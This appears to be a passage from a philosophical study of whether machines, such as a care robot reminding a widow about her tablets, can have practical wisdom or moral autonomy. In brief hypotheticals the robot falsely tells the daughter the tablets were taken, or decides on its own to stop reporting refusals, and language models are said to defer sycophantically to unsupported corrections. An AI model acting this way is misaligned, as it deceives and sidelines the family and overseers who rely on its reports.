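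### A reminder system that scored duties

In machine ethics, Susan and Michael Anderson's medication-reminder system was a clear attempt to make moral decisions by determinative judgement alone. It scored how well each available action satisfied certain duties, then chose between the actions using a decision principle derived from cases. A small version with invented numbers shows how such a system can work.

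Suppose the robot can either wait or report a refusal. It scores each action from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on two duties, preventing harm and respecting the woman's choice. On respecting her choice, waiting always scores +2 and reporting −1, a difference of 3 points. The scores for preventing harm depend on the medicine. Suppose also that a panel of ethicists gives its verdict on three training cases.

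| Medicine refused | Harm score if the robot waits | Harm score if it reports | Advantage of reporting | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can safely wait until morning | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Slight harm if missed | −1 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Dangerous to miss | −2 | +2 | 4 | Report |

A learning program now searches for a principle that agrees with all three verdicts. "Report if reporting is better by at least 1 point on preventing harm" gives the wrong answer for the slightly harmful case. Raising the threshold to 2 gives the right answer in all three cases, so the program adopts that version.

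Tonight's tablet becomes more important as the hours pass, so waiting scores 0 on preventing harm at eight o'clock, −1 at ten and −2 at midnight. Reporting scores 0 throughout. Its advantage over waiting rises from 0 to 1 to 2, and the robot messages the daughter at midnight. The family did not say how soon to report a refusal, and the system has worked out an answer that a nurse could check line by line. However, thresholds of 3 and 4 also fit the three training cases, and with either of them the robot would not report tonight. The panel would have to judge more cases to determine which threshold is right.

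More cases would not solve every problem, because much of the judging happens before the system does any arithmetic. Somebody has already decided that the woman's "no" is a refusal and that reporting it scores −1 on respecting her choice. That score may be fair if she regards the message as telling tales, but it should be higher if she has agreed that her daughter should know. The scores also leave out the anniversary, so the system treats a widow's wish to sit alone exactly like a dislike of the tablet's taste.

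The designers could add a third duty, to console, and a third action, saying something about the husband first. The system would then weigh these too, but it could not have discovered that they were missing. Without these additions, it would receive the same inputs on Thursday as on Tuesday, compute the same scores and wait until midnight again.

### Whether learned models escape the regress

A neural network classifies the woman's reply without looking up a rule, so it does not need a second rule for applying the first. In one sense, it therefore escapes the regress. Kant thought the regress ends in a talent that people acquire by practice rather than instruction, which seems similar to how a network is trained.

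But a program made of written rules escapes the regress in the same sense, because the processor carries out each instruction without first interpreting it. Any mechanism that produces an output ends the regress, even if the output is wrong. Kant's doctor could have reached *some* diagnosis by tossing a coin, but he needed judgement to recognise typhoid correctly.

During training, the network's label usually counts as correct if it matches the one people have supplied. When the network labels tonight's "no" a refusal, it extends their judgements to a new sound. A trainee carer also starts by copying other people's judgements, but she may come to see that her teachers were wrong about something. Dumouchel answers the objection that human beings often judge badly by pointing out that they still distinguish good judgements from bad ones, and that an outstanding judgement can give them a new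 norm.

In 2019, Dumouchel claimed that "today's artificial systems" cannot judge without a rule. He attributed this partly to how they learn, which he thought makes them reassert a single point of view whatever happens. His claim is harder to assess for language models that write free text. A classifier can only choose among the labels it was given, but a language model can describe the woman's "no" in words nobody listed in advance. That description might be a real discovery about the case, or it might recombine what people have written about similar cases. To tell which, we need to define the ability to judge without a rule more exactly.

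### Three abilities that pass for judgement

Learned models can plainly *fit a new case to old patterns*. If the woman says "I lost him six years ago today" without using the word "anniversary", a well-trained model can still respond as it did to the earlier wording. This is useful, and it is much of what a competent carer does on an ordinary evening. It doesn't require reflective judgement, because the categories stay the same.

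Reflective judgement begins when someone finds that no available concept fits. Engineers have a rough substitute for this finding, which is to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a robot's classifier has three labels, "accepts", "refuses" and "did not hear", and gives each a probability, which together must add up to 1. When the woman says, "He always brought them to me with my tea," the classifier gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If its makers have set the threshold at 0.70, the robot will treat all three labels as doubtful and call a nurse.

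The substitute is unreliable in both directions. A noisy microphone could produce the same three numbers when she has said yes. On Thursday, her clear "no" might score 0.97 for "refuses", so the robot would be confident on the evening when the label leaves out what matters. The probabilities show only how the classifier divides its answer among the labels it has, not whether those labels are the right ones.

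A language model could instead respond that none of the labels is adequate. To test whether it could recognise this, the testers would need to mix cases where the labels fail with cases that merely sound strange. A model that rejected the labels every time the woman mentioned her husband would only have learned another pattern. The model would also have to search for a better concept, because Kant includes that search in reflective judgement. On Thursday the better concept is a familiar one, worsening memory, and the carer's achievement is recognising that it applies.

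*Revising one's standard for a reason* goes further, because the robot has to change a standard it already uses, and do so in response to something that counts against that standard. Suppose the robot treats any dose taken after nine o'clock as a failure. The daughter brings a doctor's letter saying that this tablet works just as well at eleven. A visiting nephew tells the robot, at least as insistently, to stop bothering his aunt about the time, but gives no reason. If the robot relaxes its standard equally for both of them, it is responding to pressure. Relaxing it only for the daughter, and only for this tablet, would be some evidence that the robot is responding to the reason.

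The robot's makers might read the doctor's letter and retrain the model on new examples until it accepts late doses. The robot's standard would then have changed for a good reason, but the makers, not the robot, would have considered that reason. In the same way, a pilot who steers better only because the shipowner has replaced his instruments has not corrected himself. Ess's point about learning from mistakes concerns this ability more than the other two.

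### Answering for a judgement

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, gives a stricter account of what revising for a reason involves. He calls it epistemic answerability, roughly the ability to answer for what one takes to be true. A cat that has learned to associate the sound of a tin opener with food expects to eat when it hears one, but it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence of food. A person who sees a food truck's window close and judges that the truck has shut commits herself to that claim, and ought to withdraw it if the window opens again. She need not deliberate constantly. Like Dewey, Rousse thinks reflection starts when habits fail, and he adds that a challenge from another person can also start it.

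Rousse sets four requirements for an artificial system, and the repeated anniversary shows what each would add. The first is to keep track of commitments. When the robot accepts on Tuesday that the woman's husband died on this date, it must store that as a position it has taken and may later have to defend or give up. It must also detect conflicts among its commitments. When she says on Thursday that today is the anniversary, the two dates conflict because he can have died on only one of them. Fairly ordinary software could catch this, and Rousse mentions existing research on systems that find and resolve contradictions in what they have stored. On Thursday, such a system would help the robot more than greater sensitivity to grief would.

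Rousse also requires the robot to be motivated to get things right. Without that motivation, it might overwrite Tuesday's date with Thursday's, which would remove the contradiction but leave the mistake. Finally, the robot must revise its commitments because it has encountered something that shows they are wrong. It must be able to do this while in use, and the changes must last. For example, it might ask the daughter, learn that her father died in March, and withdraw both dates. It should then also reconsider its decision to wait an hour, which it based on Tuesday being the anniversary.

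According to Rousse, current language models clearly fail this standard. They often accept a user's correction at once, even when their first answer was right and the user has given no support for the objection, and training that rewards deference encourages this. A model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" has produced a suitable response, but in his view it has not withdrawn a commitment. He calls this the difference between causal updating and normative revision. His argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiments of his own. Researchers can measure how readily a given model yields to an unsupported objection, and different training might change this.

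It is less clear what would count as revising a claim *because* it was wrong. Human revisions have causes too, so a machine's revision can't be disqualified merely for having one. An observer could check whether a robot resists bad objections and yields to good ones, keeps the correction the following week, and adjusts the other beliefs that depended on it. Even then, Rousse could object that the robot did not care whether it was right. He takes seriously the possibility that a future system might have the competence without any experience, and says that such a system would be unable to "give a damn". Sullins, who asks for a functional equivalent, might be satisfied if the robot passed these checks, but for Rousse they would leave out part of what makes a commitment one's own.

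Rousse's requirements for machines concern beliefs about facts. He thinks many human desires are similarly answerable to what is good, but he does not make this a requirement for machines. A robot could therefore meet all four requirements, correct every date in its records, and still judge an evening by the number of doses swallowed. To revise that measure, it would have to treat the woman's distress as evidence that the measure was wrong, rather than as an obstacle to the next dose.

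People might not want to buy such a robot. Dumouchel thinks that present systems are limited partly because people do not want automated systems that can "change their mind", and he sees no reason to regard the limit as permanent. A family might well be alarmed to find that the robot had decided on its own that the daughter need not hear about refusals. They could instead let the robot propose a change and have the nurse decide. If the robot reported that the nine o'clock limit seemed to upset the woman and did her no good, it would have done some of the reflective work, and the nurse would still be responsible for the new rule.

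## Arguments that no machine can be practically wise

Dumouchel saw no reason to think that machines could never change a rule for a good reason. Other philosophers argue that no improvement in hardware or training could give a machine practical wisdom. Their arguments appeal to the kind of ability that phronesis is, the reasons from which a good person acts, the mathematical limits of computation, or the feelings and the life that a machine lacks. To succeed, such an argument has to exclude machines without also excluding people, who are sometimes practically wise. It also matters whether the argument excludes only phronesis in Aristotle's full sense or both that and the functional equivalent that Sullins proposes.

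### A power that no program could have

Groff and Symons argue from the nature of phronesis itself.

1. The right thing to do depends on particular and changing circumstances, so no rule picks out the wise action in every situation.
2. A practically wise person can pick it out all the same. Her ability therefore consists neither in applying rules nor in generalising from past cases.
3. A computer program can only apply rules or extend the patterns in its training examples.
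4. So no program can have her ability.

Groff and Symons allow, for the sake of argument, that a machine could have natural virtue, meaning good habits without wisdom. Engineers might train a system on a large set of praiseworthy decisions until it responded well to most new situations. It would have no emotions, but it would act as a person with suitable emotions would. They call this "nice teenager level", after Rosalind Hursthouse's suggestion that we can understand full virtue by asking what a morally mature adult has that nice adolescents lack.

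Nice teenagers struggle when values conflict. In one of Groff and Symons's examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is at a conference. She then gets the chance to see Primus, a band she has wanted to hear all her life, but she would have to stay away overnight. Some people would forgive her for going, while an adolescent might insist that a promise is a promise. Designers could train a machine on examples of both kinds of value, but it would also need to tell which matters more in a given case. Groff and Symons ask whether a third training set could teach it this, and whether the result would then need ranking too. They also expect such a machine to be a conformist, because it aims at outputs that are typical of its training data and cannot criticise the data.

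The best reply is that a system can follow rules at one level and be flexible at another. Every step a neural network takes is arithmetic, so in one sense it follows rules exactly. It doesn't follow that the network contains a rule about promises and concerts, or that anybody could state a moral rule that predicts its answers. Human brains may be similar. If neurons behave regularly, even if only statistically, a wise person's decision about the geraniums also comes from regular processes. Then either nobody is practically wise or regular processes can produce practical wisdom.

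Groff and Symons avoid this choice by rejecting the metaphysics behind it. They call "nomological" the view that causation consists of regular sequences of events, whether certain or probable. On their own neo-Aristotelian view, things act because they have powers, and laws of nature only describe how things with those powers behave. Habits at least look like regular sequences, but phronesis does not, because the only regularity one can find in it is that it "reliably identifies the correct course of action". They accept that anyone who believes in phronesis, as they understand it, must give up the nomological view. They also concede that little of their argument will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians, who see no need to distinguish the nice teenager from the wise adult.

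The argument therefore depends on the claim that phronesis is not a regular process at *any* level, which is much stronger than the claim that no moral rule describes it. Someone confident that brains work by regular processes can accept everything Aristotle observed about wise people and conclude that wisdom is compatible with regularity. Even a believer in powers need not agree with Groff and Symons about machines, since Groff and Symons hold that artefacts have powers too. They would also have to show that running a program could never give an artefact this particular power. Their evidence is that conventional machine learning doesn't seem able to do so, which is a judgement about present techniques.

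Groff and Symons object to artificial phronesis on the grounds that no code works the way phronesis does, but Sullins asks only for a functional equivalent. Their claim that machines will remain rigid and conformist when values conflict is more troubling for him. This is a prediction about behaviour, so experiments on trained models can test it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. They find that the usual philosophical arguments against such weapons often lack substance, and offer two objections of their own.

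Their first objection starts from the claim, which Groff and Symons share, that nobody can codify moral judgement in rules. Judging well takes abilities such as moral imagination, seeing a fact as a moral consideration, or having moral experiences with a certain felt quality. They hold that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, and so cannot replicate human moral judgement.

But a machine may still be able to learn a task that people can't codify. Nobody can write down the rules they use to recognise a friend's face, yet trained networks recognise faces very well. So the objection depends on the claim that robots cannot have the abilities listed, which is more plausible for some abilities than for others. If moral imagination means thinking up possible actions and working out how they would affect people, a machine might well have some of it. Felt experience is much harder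 to attribute to a machine, and whether moral agency requires consciousness is a large, separate dispute.

The second objection grants that a machine's decisions might match those of good people in every case. Purves and colleagues argue that the machine would still not make them for the right reasons. Their argument has three premises: a fully good action must be done for the right reasons; acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as a belief combined with a desire, or the recognition that a fact counts in favour of doing something; and a machine has no such states. If these premises hold, a machine's decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, however well they turned out.

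Suppose two carers both sit with the widow on the anniversary and delay her tablets, one because she is grieving and the other in the hope of being in her will. Most people would think less of the second carer's conduct even if the widow never found out. But that carer has a bad motive, while the robot, on this argument, has no motive at all. Nobody thinks a family's rescue is any worse because the smoke alarm that woke them felt no concern for them. Purves and colleagues therefore need to show that merely lacking the right reasons is a defect.

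This is easier to believe about killing than about reminders, because one might think that nobody should be killed unless a person has taken the decision seriously. Purves and colleagues hope their objections do not count against autonomous technology other than weapons. But their premises about reasons are general, so the objections would also count against the care robot unless they added a premise about killing.

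A functionalist, who thinks that a belief or desire is any state that functions as one, would challenge the premise that machines lack the necessary mental states. Suppose the robot waits because it has represented the woman as grieving, and would have messaged the daughter at once if it had represented her as merely tired. In some sense, her grief was its reason for waiting. Purves and colleagues could answer that her grief only *caused* the robot to wait, in the way that rain causes a sensor to close a skylight. The second objection depends on whether that answer is right.

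If the argument is sound, it excludes machines from full phronesis, which requires choosing good acts for their own sake. It doesn't rule out the weakened version, because it starts from the assumption that the machine performs perfectly. The widow might still care about the difference on some occasions. A reminder about her tablets is as useful from a machine as from a person, but "I'm so sorry about your husband" is true only if the speaker is sorry.

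### Turing's halting problem

Some philosophers look to mathematics for a limit on what machines can do. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can solve it in every case. It is *intractable* if an algorithm can solve it but would need an unrealistic amount of time or memory. These two limits have very different consequences for machine ethics.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no algorithm can do this.

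1. Suppose that someone has written a checker that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. She could then use it to write a contrary program. This takes the text of some program and runs the checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the checker answers "stops", the contrary program loops forever. If it answers "runs forever", the contrary program stops.
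3. Now she gives the contrary program its own text. Whatever the checker answers about it, the contrary program does the opposite.
4. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program, so nobody can write a checker that is always right.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this result to machines that infer their moral principles from data. He imagines a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has decided to strike an airbase and locked its course. Civilians then gather near the target, presumably as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If the computation never finishes, the drone will hit the base without having made a new decision, because its earlier one still stands. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish in advance that the drone will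 always reach a new decision. Because he holds that a moral agent must decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that such a drone is not a moral agent.

However, Turing's result rules out only a checker that works for *every* program. Engineers can often prove that a particular program stops, and they can design programs to make this easy. A typical neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. Engineers can add a timer to a program that might search forever, so that the drone aborts the strike if it has not decided within two seconds. Passamonti could object that running out of time is not deciding about the civilians. That is true, but the drone would still spare them, and the engineers would have chosen that default with such cases in mind. A care robot could telephone a nurse whenever its planning took too long.

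Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always make a new decision, even if only to carry on. But people sometimes freeze, and nobody can guarantee that a given operator won't. If moral agency required certainty about every possible situation, no human would be a moral agent either. The argument depends far more on this demand for certainty than on Turing, and the demand is too strong for any kind of moral agency, full or weaker.

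Passamonti limits his conclusion to machines that learn their principles, because nobody can inspect what they have learned. He leaves machines with written rules for further study. The halting problem doesn't support this distinction, since it applies equally to written programs. People have good reason to worry about systems they can't inspect, but that worry has little to do with whether those systems halt.

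### Moral problems that take too long

Intractability raises a more serious difficulty, because it affects problems that a robot could easily meet in practice. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with the example of a salad bar. The taste of a salad doesn't follow from the tastes of its ingredients, since somebody may love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes but hate them together. To be sure of finding the best salad, you have to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads. Assessing them at one per second would take about 34 years.

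Even a computer that checked a billion salads per second would need about a second for thirty ingredients, thirteen days for fifty and more than 36 years for sixty. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking every combination does not meet this standard, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new ingredient.

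Actions combine in the same way. It may be right to comfort the widow and right to message her daughter, but wrong to send the message while the widow is talking about her husband. If the order matters, *n* actions can form *n*! plans (*n* multiplied by every smaller positive whole number). Ten actions give 3,628,800 plans. A robot that checked a billion plans per second would need about 77 years to check every plan for twenty actions.

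Explaining what has happened can be just as hard. Finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, such as why the woman refused, is intractable in general, and so is guaranteeing a good approximation. Both results assume, as most computer scientists believe, that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. Some planning problems are undecidable, including finding the best policy over an unlimited future when one can observe only part of the situation. Looking after someone whose thoughts are hidden, with no fixed end date, is a similar problem.

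Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. The results are less discouraging for small tasks, because many problems that are intractable in general become manageable when some part of the input is small. The care robot, for example, has four possible responses to the widow's refusal, which make only fifteen combinations.

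Learning might seem to avoid the search altogether, because an agent that has already learned what to do need not work it out again. Stenseke therefore asks how many examples a learner needs. Suppose it chooses from a finite set of |H| candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks a rule that fits all its examples. The following number of examples is enough to give it a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule that is wrong in at most a proportion ε of similar new cases:

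n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 369 examples. If the robot instead records thirty yes-or-no facts about each evening and considers every possible way of sorting evenings into "wait" and "report", there are 2 raised to the power 2³⁰ candidate rules. The formula then gives about 15 billion evenings, or roughly forty million years.

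Learning is therefore practical only if somebody narrows the candidates first, for example by assuming that certain facts matter or that similar evenings call for similar responses. Stenseke thinks the main problem for moral machine learning is justifying such assumptions, not carrying out the computation. The medication system that left out the anniversary had this problem. Human learners also make assumptions, some probably from evolution and many from their upbringing, and those can be bad too.

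Whether the limits on computation apply to people depends on how far human thinking is computation. Stenseke proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that human moral thinking must also be tractable. He admits that conclusions about human morality rest on speculative assumptions. Someone who believes that the mind does more than compute could argue that people escape these limits, but there is little sign that they do, since nobody picks out the best of a billion plans by insight.

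On Sullins's account, wise people quickly discard most of what they could do, so they don't seem to look for the best of a billion plans. If they then settle for an action that is good enough, a proof that no machine can find the best one does not count against machine phronesis, in either the full sense or a weaker one. Stenseke's results would show that no machine can be wise only if wisdom meant finding the best solution, and by that standard people would fail as well. Stenseke suggests that a moral theory may need revising if it demands more computation than its followers can manage.

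### Making and acting

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo‑aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, base their case on Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*), which aims at a separate product, and acting (*praxis*). Aristotle uses this distinction to separate craft from practical wisdom.

1. Practical wisdom is excellence in acting. An act of generosity, for example, has its purpose in the agent, who becomes a more generous person by doing it.
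2. Only voluntary conduct counts as acting in this sense. It has to begin in the agent's own will, and she has to know what she is doing and what it is for.
3. A machine has no desires, and people outside it have set its goal. It can only find means to that goal.
4. So a machine never acts in this sense, and it cannot be excellent at acting.

Sison and Redín add that people judge products and actions differently. Whether a person or a machine made a good chair matters little, but an action is good only if what the agent does, her intention and the circumstances are all good, so someone who gives money to the poor for publicity deserves no credit. Sison and Redín also claim that rules alone determine whether a product is excellent, so a machine, which cannot depart from its rules, is suited to making things. Aristotle would probably disagree about the rules, since he says that doctors and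 navigators also have to judge what suits the occasion.

A care robot may not make anything. In the *Politics*, Aristotle separates instruments of production from instruments of action, such as a bed, whose use produces no further object. Sison and Redín place robots among the instruments of production, which suits a robot that welds car doors, but a robot that keeps a widow company seems more like the bed. This doesn't make the robot an agent, since a bed isn't one either, but it shows that the argument depends mainly on voluntariness.

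An obvious reply to the argument about voluntariness is that people can come to act voluntarily even though they did not choose their first goals, many of which came from their genes and parents. Sison and Redín also mention that a machine's power comes from outside, but people get their energy from outside too, as food. Sison and Redín can answer that a living thing turns food into its own substance and moves itself towards its own growth. Aristotle calls the source of this self-movement the soul, and in human beings the same soul makes reason and free choice possible. On this view, nobody could separate free choice from human life and install it in a robot.

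Sison and Redín insist on taking the soul into account even though nobody can verify it empirically. Without this premise, their argument describes how certain abilities occur together in human beings but doesn't show that they could never occur separately. Their point that the care robot, unlike a living thing, has no obvious good of its own doesn't depend on the soul.

### Feeling, a body and a past

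According to Sison and Redín, a being must be able to feel to value anything, and must value something to act for moral reasons. This suggests another argument that machines cannot be wise. Seeing what a situation calls for requires feeling, only a being whose life can go well or badly can feel, and a robot has no such life.

The first of these claims can mean two things. Feelings may be a *means* of noticing what matters, as when a carer feels a pang at the silence in the room and realises that the woman is not being difficult. A machine might notice the same thing by other means. Groff and Symons allow, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine without emotions could act as if it had good emotional habits. But Aristotle also treats having the right feelings as *part* of virtue, so someone who did every kind thing coldly would not be fully virtuous even if she never missed anything.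 On this second reading, nothing can substitute for the feeling, because the feeling itself is required. The claim then excludes an unfeeling robot from full phronesis but leaves the weakened version possible.

Perhaps a person also needs a life of her own to learn what loss is, and can then respond well to other people's losses. A doctor doesn't need a personal stake in each case, since she can give wise advice about a disease that she will never have. But she has probably been ill with something, and she may have lost people she loved. We don't know how much of this understanding of loss a language model can get second-hand.

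The philosopher Eduardo Mendieta and the engineer Alan Wagner stress the agent's history in *The Aristotelian Robot* (2024). They claim that human beings become moral through socialisation rather than being born moral, and that morality involves emotion before it involves reason. In their account, a moral being's feelings relate to some narrative, and narrative gives people a sense of a moral "I", the author of their own conduct.

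A care robot could easily keep a record of every evening, but to have a narrative in this sense, it would have to treat last month's lecture about the pillbox as something it did itself and would not do again. A person cannot hand her past to somebody else, but a manufacturer could restore an older version of the robot that had never given the lecture, or copy the robot's record into a thousand others, which would make it hard to say which of them should regret the lecture.

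Yet Mendieta and Wagner argue that Aristotelian virtue ethics is the most promising way to develop artificial moral and social agents. The same facts about how human beings become moral can support either an objection to moral robots or a plan for making them, depending on whether a robot could go through a similar process.

The roboticist Pietro Morasso thinks that only some kinds of robot could be practically wise. His working hypothesis in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) is that ethical behaviour, and possibly wisdom, grows out of having a body, developing, and living with others. Human nervous systems start learning from the body's interaction with its surroundings before birth, and people later learn about their own limits and that they will die. Morasso calls foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind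 today's chatbots, "ethically agnostic" however much information they absorb. He doubts that choosing ethical training data or adding a system of values afterwards could make them reliable without supervision. He also doubts that putting such a model in a robot's body would help much, because the systems for reasoning and movement would remain very different in kind.

His alternative is to start with "baby robots" that have a minimal set of abilities and learn in close contact with human companions. They might run on neuromorphic chips, which combine memory and processing as the brain does. These chips also use less energy than ordinary processors, though that has no obvious bearing on ethics. Morasso admits that there is no solid general theory yet for designing the algorithms, and he reports no experiment comparing a robot educated in this way with one that uses a foundation model. People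 have bodies, childhoods, teachers and mortality all at once, so the human case cannot show which of them are necessary for ethics. A body alone is clearly not enough, since cats and cruel people have bodies.

Morasso therefore does not argue that no machine could be wise, although he calls general artificial wisdom a badly posed or dangerous goal. His hypothesis does imply that foundation models will behave unreliably when they act alone, which casts doubt on whether machines built on them could have the weakened version of phronesis. If a robot built on such a model looked after people like the widow for years without needing supervision, and dealt with refusals and false anniversaries as well as good carers do, that would be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

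### Whether to accept a weaker standard

Sison and Redín reject relaxing the standard for moral agents. They write that attempts to build practical wisdom into AI produce at best "quasi-practical wisdom" and make disputable concessions on essential matters. In their view, lowering the standard would mean treating AI as if it were a moral agent and entering "the realm of fictional ethics".

That complaint is fair to make about a company that advertises its robot as caring, but less fair to an engineer who claims only that her robot does part of what a wise carer does. A flight simulator doesn't fly, but an autopilot does fly the aircraft, even though it has no idea where the passengers are going or why. Artificial practical wisdom could resemble either, depending on what someone relies on it for. A robot might really keep the widow safe and leave her in peace for an hour, but if she needs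 someone to care that her husband is dead, a robot that feels nothing can only simulate caring.

Her family could accept all the arguments about reasons and feelings and still use the robot. They might let it decide when to ask again about the tablets, while making sure one of them phones her on the anniversary.

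## Autonomy as running unsupervised and as governing oneself

A family that lets a care robot decide when to ask again about the tablets has given it autonomy in the engineer's sense. Few people would say that the robot governs itself as the widow does when she decides how to spend the anniversary. Writers on robots use "autonomy" for both, and for at least two meanings in between, and some arguments about responsibility and rights go wrong as a result.

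### Four meanings of autonomy

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use a definition by Amitai and Oren Etzioni to make the engineer's sense more precise. On this definition, a computer is autonomous if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. A remote-controlled robot doesn't qualify, and neither does one that can only follow a single programmed route. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A hammer has none, a simple satellite navigator that compares routes has very little, and one that reroutes around an accident has more. The care robot has operational autonomy whenever it hears the widow's refusal and chooses a response without human direction. It has less if it phones a nurse after every refusal.

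The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders instead use "autonomy" to mean the ability to change one's own state without outside prompting. Fabio Tollon discusses this idea in *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal issue edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019), and gives a thermostat as an example of something that changes state. The example is odd, because cold air prompts the thermostat. The care robot's clock is a better one, since at eight o'clock it moves the robot from waiting to reminding although nothing in the room has changed. A robot can start itself and still be under close supervision, for instance if a nurse has to approve every word it says. But an alarm clock starts itself too, and Kant mentions a similar device in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a clockwork roasting spit that turns by itself once wound. He thought that people would be no freer than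 the spit if their freedom meant only that the causes of their actions lay inside them.

Autonomy can also mean setting or revising one's own goals. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, finds the most vivid unease about autonomous AI in the idea of a superintelligence that generates its own goals, which diverge from ours. Present robots mostly choose the means to goals that people set. Etzioni and Etzioni quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a robot with the goal of making a good dinner. It might surprise its owner with a dish it invented, but it can't decide to murder him. The care robot likewise chooses between reminders, delays and messages to get the widow to take her tablets. It would show more autonomy if it concluded that her peace mattered more than a full record of doses and made her peace its goal. However, if its makers had told it to look after her well-being, the same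 change would only be a new choice of means.

Brad Templeton, whom Etzioni and Etzioni also cite, says that a robot will be truly autonomous on the day it is told to go to work and goes to the beach instead. Kant would have disagreed, because he calls a will autonomous if it gives itself the moral law, and heteronomous if anything other than reason determines it, including its own desires. Someone who leaves work because she wants to swim has set her own goal, but desire determined her choice. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, compares the Kantian agent to a sovereign who makes the laws of an ideal kingdom and is also its humblest subject. She may make only laws that she could will everybody to follow and that never treat a person merely as a means.

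Suppose the care robot could end a difficult evening by falsely telling the daughter that her mother had taken the tablets. If every carer lied whenever the truth was inconvenient, families would stop believing reports and the lie would no longer work. A program could test each message this way and block those that fail, and Formosa and Ryan include such tests among the ways to build a moral machine. But the program would run the test because its makers had installed it. To have moral autonomy, the robot would have to recognise for itself that it must not deceive the daughter, and tell the truth for that reason.

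### From working alone to being responsible

Etzioni and Etzioni cite the military ethicist George Lucas, who complains that people who debate machine ethics often confuse machine autonomy with moral autonomy. A Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile both carry out their missions with little human oversight and adapt to unforeseen circumstances, but neither can abort its mission on moral grounds.

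This confusion matters most when someone has to take the blame. If the care robot lectures the widow about her pillbox until she cries, its manufacturer might defend itself as follows.

1. The robot was autonomous, because nobody was directing it that evening.
2. An autonomous agent is morally responsible for what it does.
3. So the robot is responsible for the lecture, and the manufacturer is not.

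The argument looks valid only because "autonomous" changes its meaning. If the word refers to operational autonomy, or running unsupervised, the first premise is true but the second is false. Tollon gives the example of a drone that flies to a location somebody has programmed into it and attacks without further help. The strike kills civilians because the location was wrong, but nobody would hold the drone responsible, since the error was human. The second premise is plausible for a morally autonomous agent, which can recognise a moral reason against what it is about to do and hold back. But the manufacturer has no support for the first premise in that sense, since the absence of a supervisor doesn't show that the robot governs itself.

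Tollon responds to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". He notes that Sparrow takes no position on whether machines could be fully autonomous, so the manufacturer's argument should not be attributed to Sparrow.

A similar mistake is to infer that a car has a right not to be overridden because it is autonomous. Doctors and liberal states regard overriding a person's autonomy as a serious wrong, and Etzioni and Etzioni think the word "autonomous" carries these associations. They would be horrified if someone rewired an autonomous person's brain, but they see nothing wrong with reprogramming a car that is causing harm.

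Sometimes the meaning seems to shift within a definition. Formosa and Ryan first define autonomy as following an algorithm without real-time input, and a few sentences later they say that an autonomous moral machine makes "ethical judgments on its own". They still mean only that no human intervenes at the time, and they mostly discuss machines without consciousness. But someone who read only the later phrase could easily imagine a robot with moral convictions.

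Tollon prefers not to call machines autonomous even in the engineer's sense. He follows Richard Alterman, who points out that people prepare a system, run it, find a fault and take it back for repair, so any intelligence it shows is largely a joint achievement. This is a good reason to share the credit and the blame between the robot and the people who developed it. But the robot is still unsupervised between repairs, and the widow's daughter would want to know that.

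Operational autonomy can at least be roughly measured. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. These are hours of human work, so the figure doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for a robot that handles medicine.

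Even if the figure rose to a year, it would not be evidence of moral autonomy. The task writers choose the goals and define success beforehand. A model that stopped halfway because it judged the task to be wrong would fail, just like a model that lacked the skill. Obedience is also poor evidence against moral autonomy. White points out that self-governing people often do as they are told, for example as members of a team or family, because they have chosen to leave a decision to somebody else.

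### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that building a robot with moral autonomy would violate Kant's ethics. White quotes him at length to answer him.

1. A Kantian moral agent is rational and free, and Kant's moral law forbids treating such a being merely as a means.
2. People want to develop artificial moral agents for the sake of human ends.
3. So in creating a Kantian machine, they would treat it merely as a means.
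4. They would therefore break the very law that they want the machine to follow.

The machine could work this out too, and Tonkens thinks it would have to regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent". He also doubts that machine ethicists want a free agent, since they aim to build a robot that never acts unethically, and a free agent could. They would also have to treat the machine as an equal member of the moral community, with rights like those of human beings.

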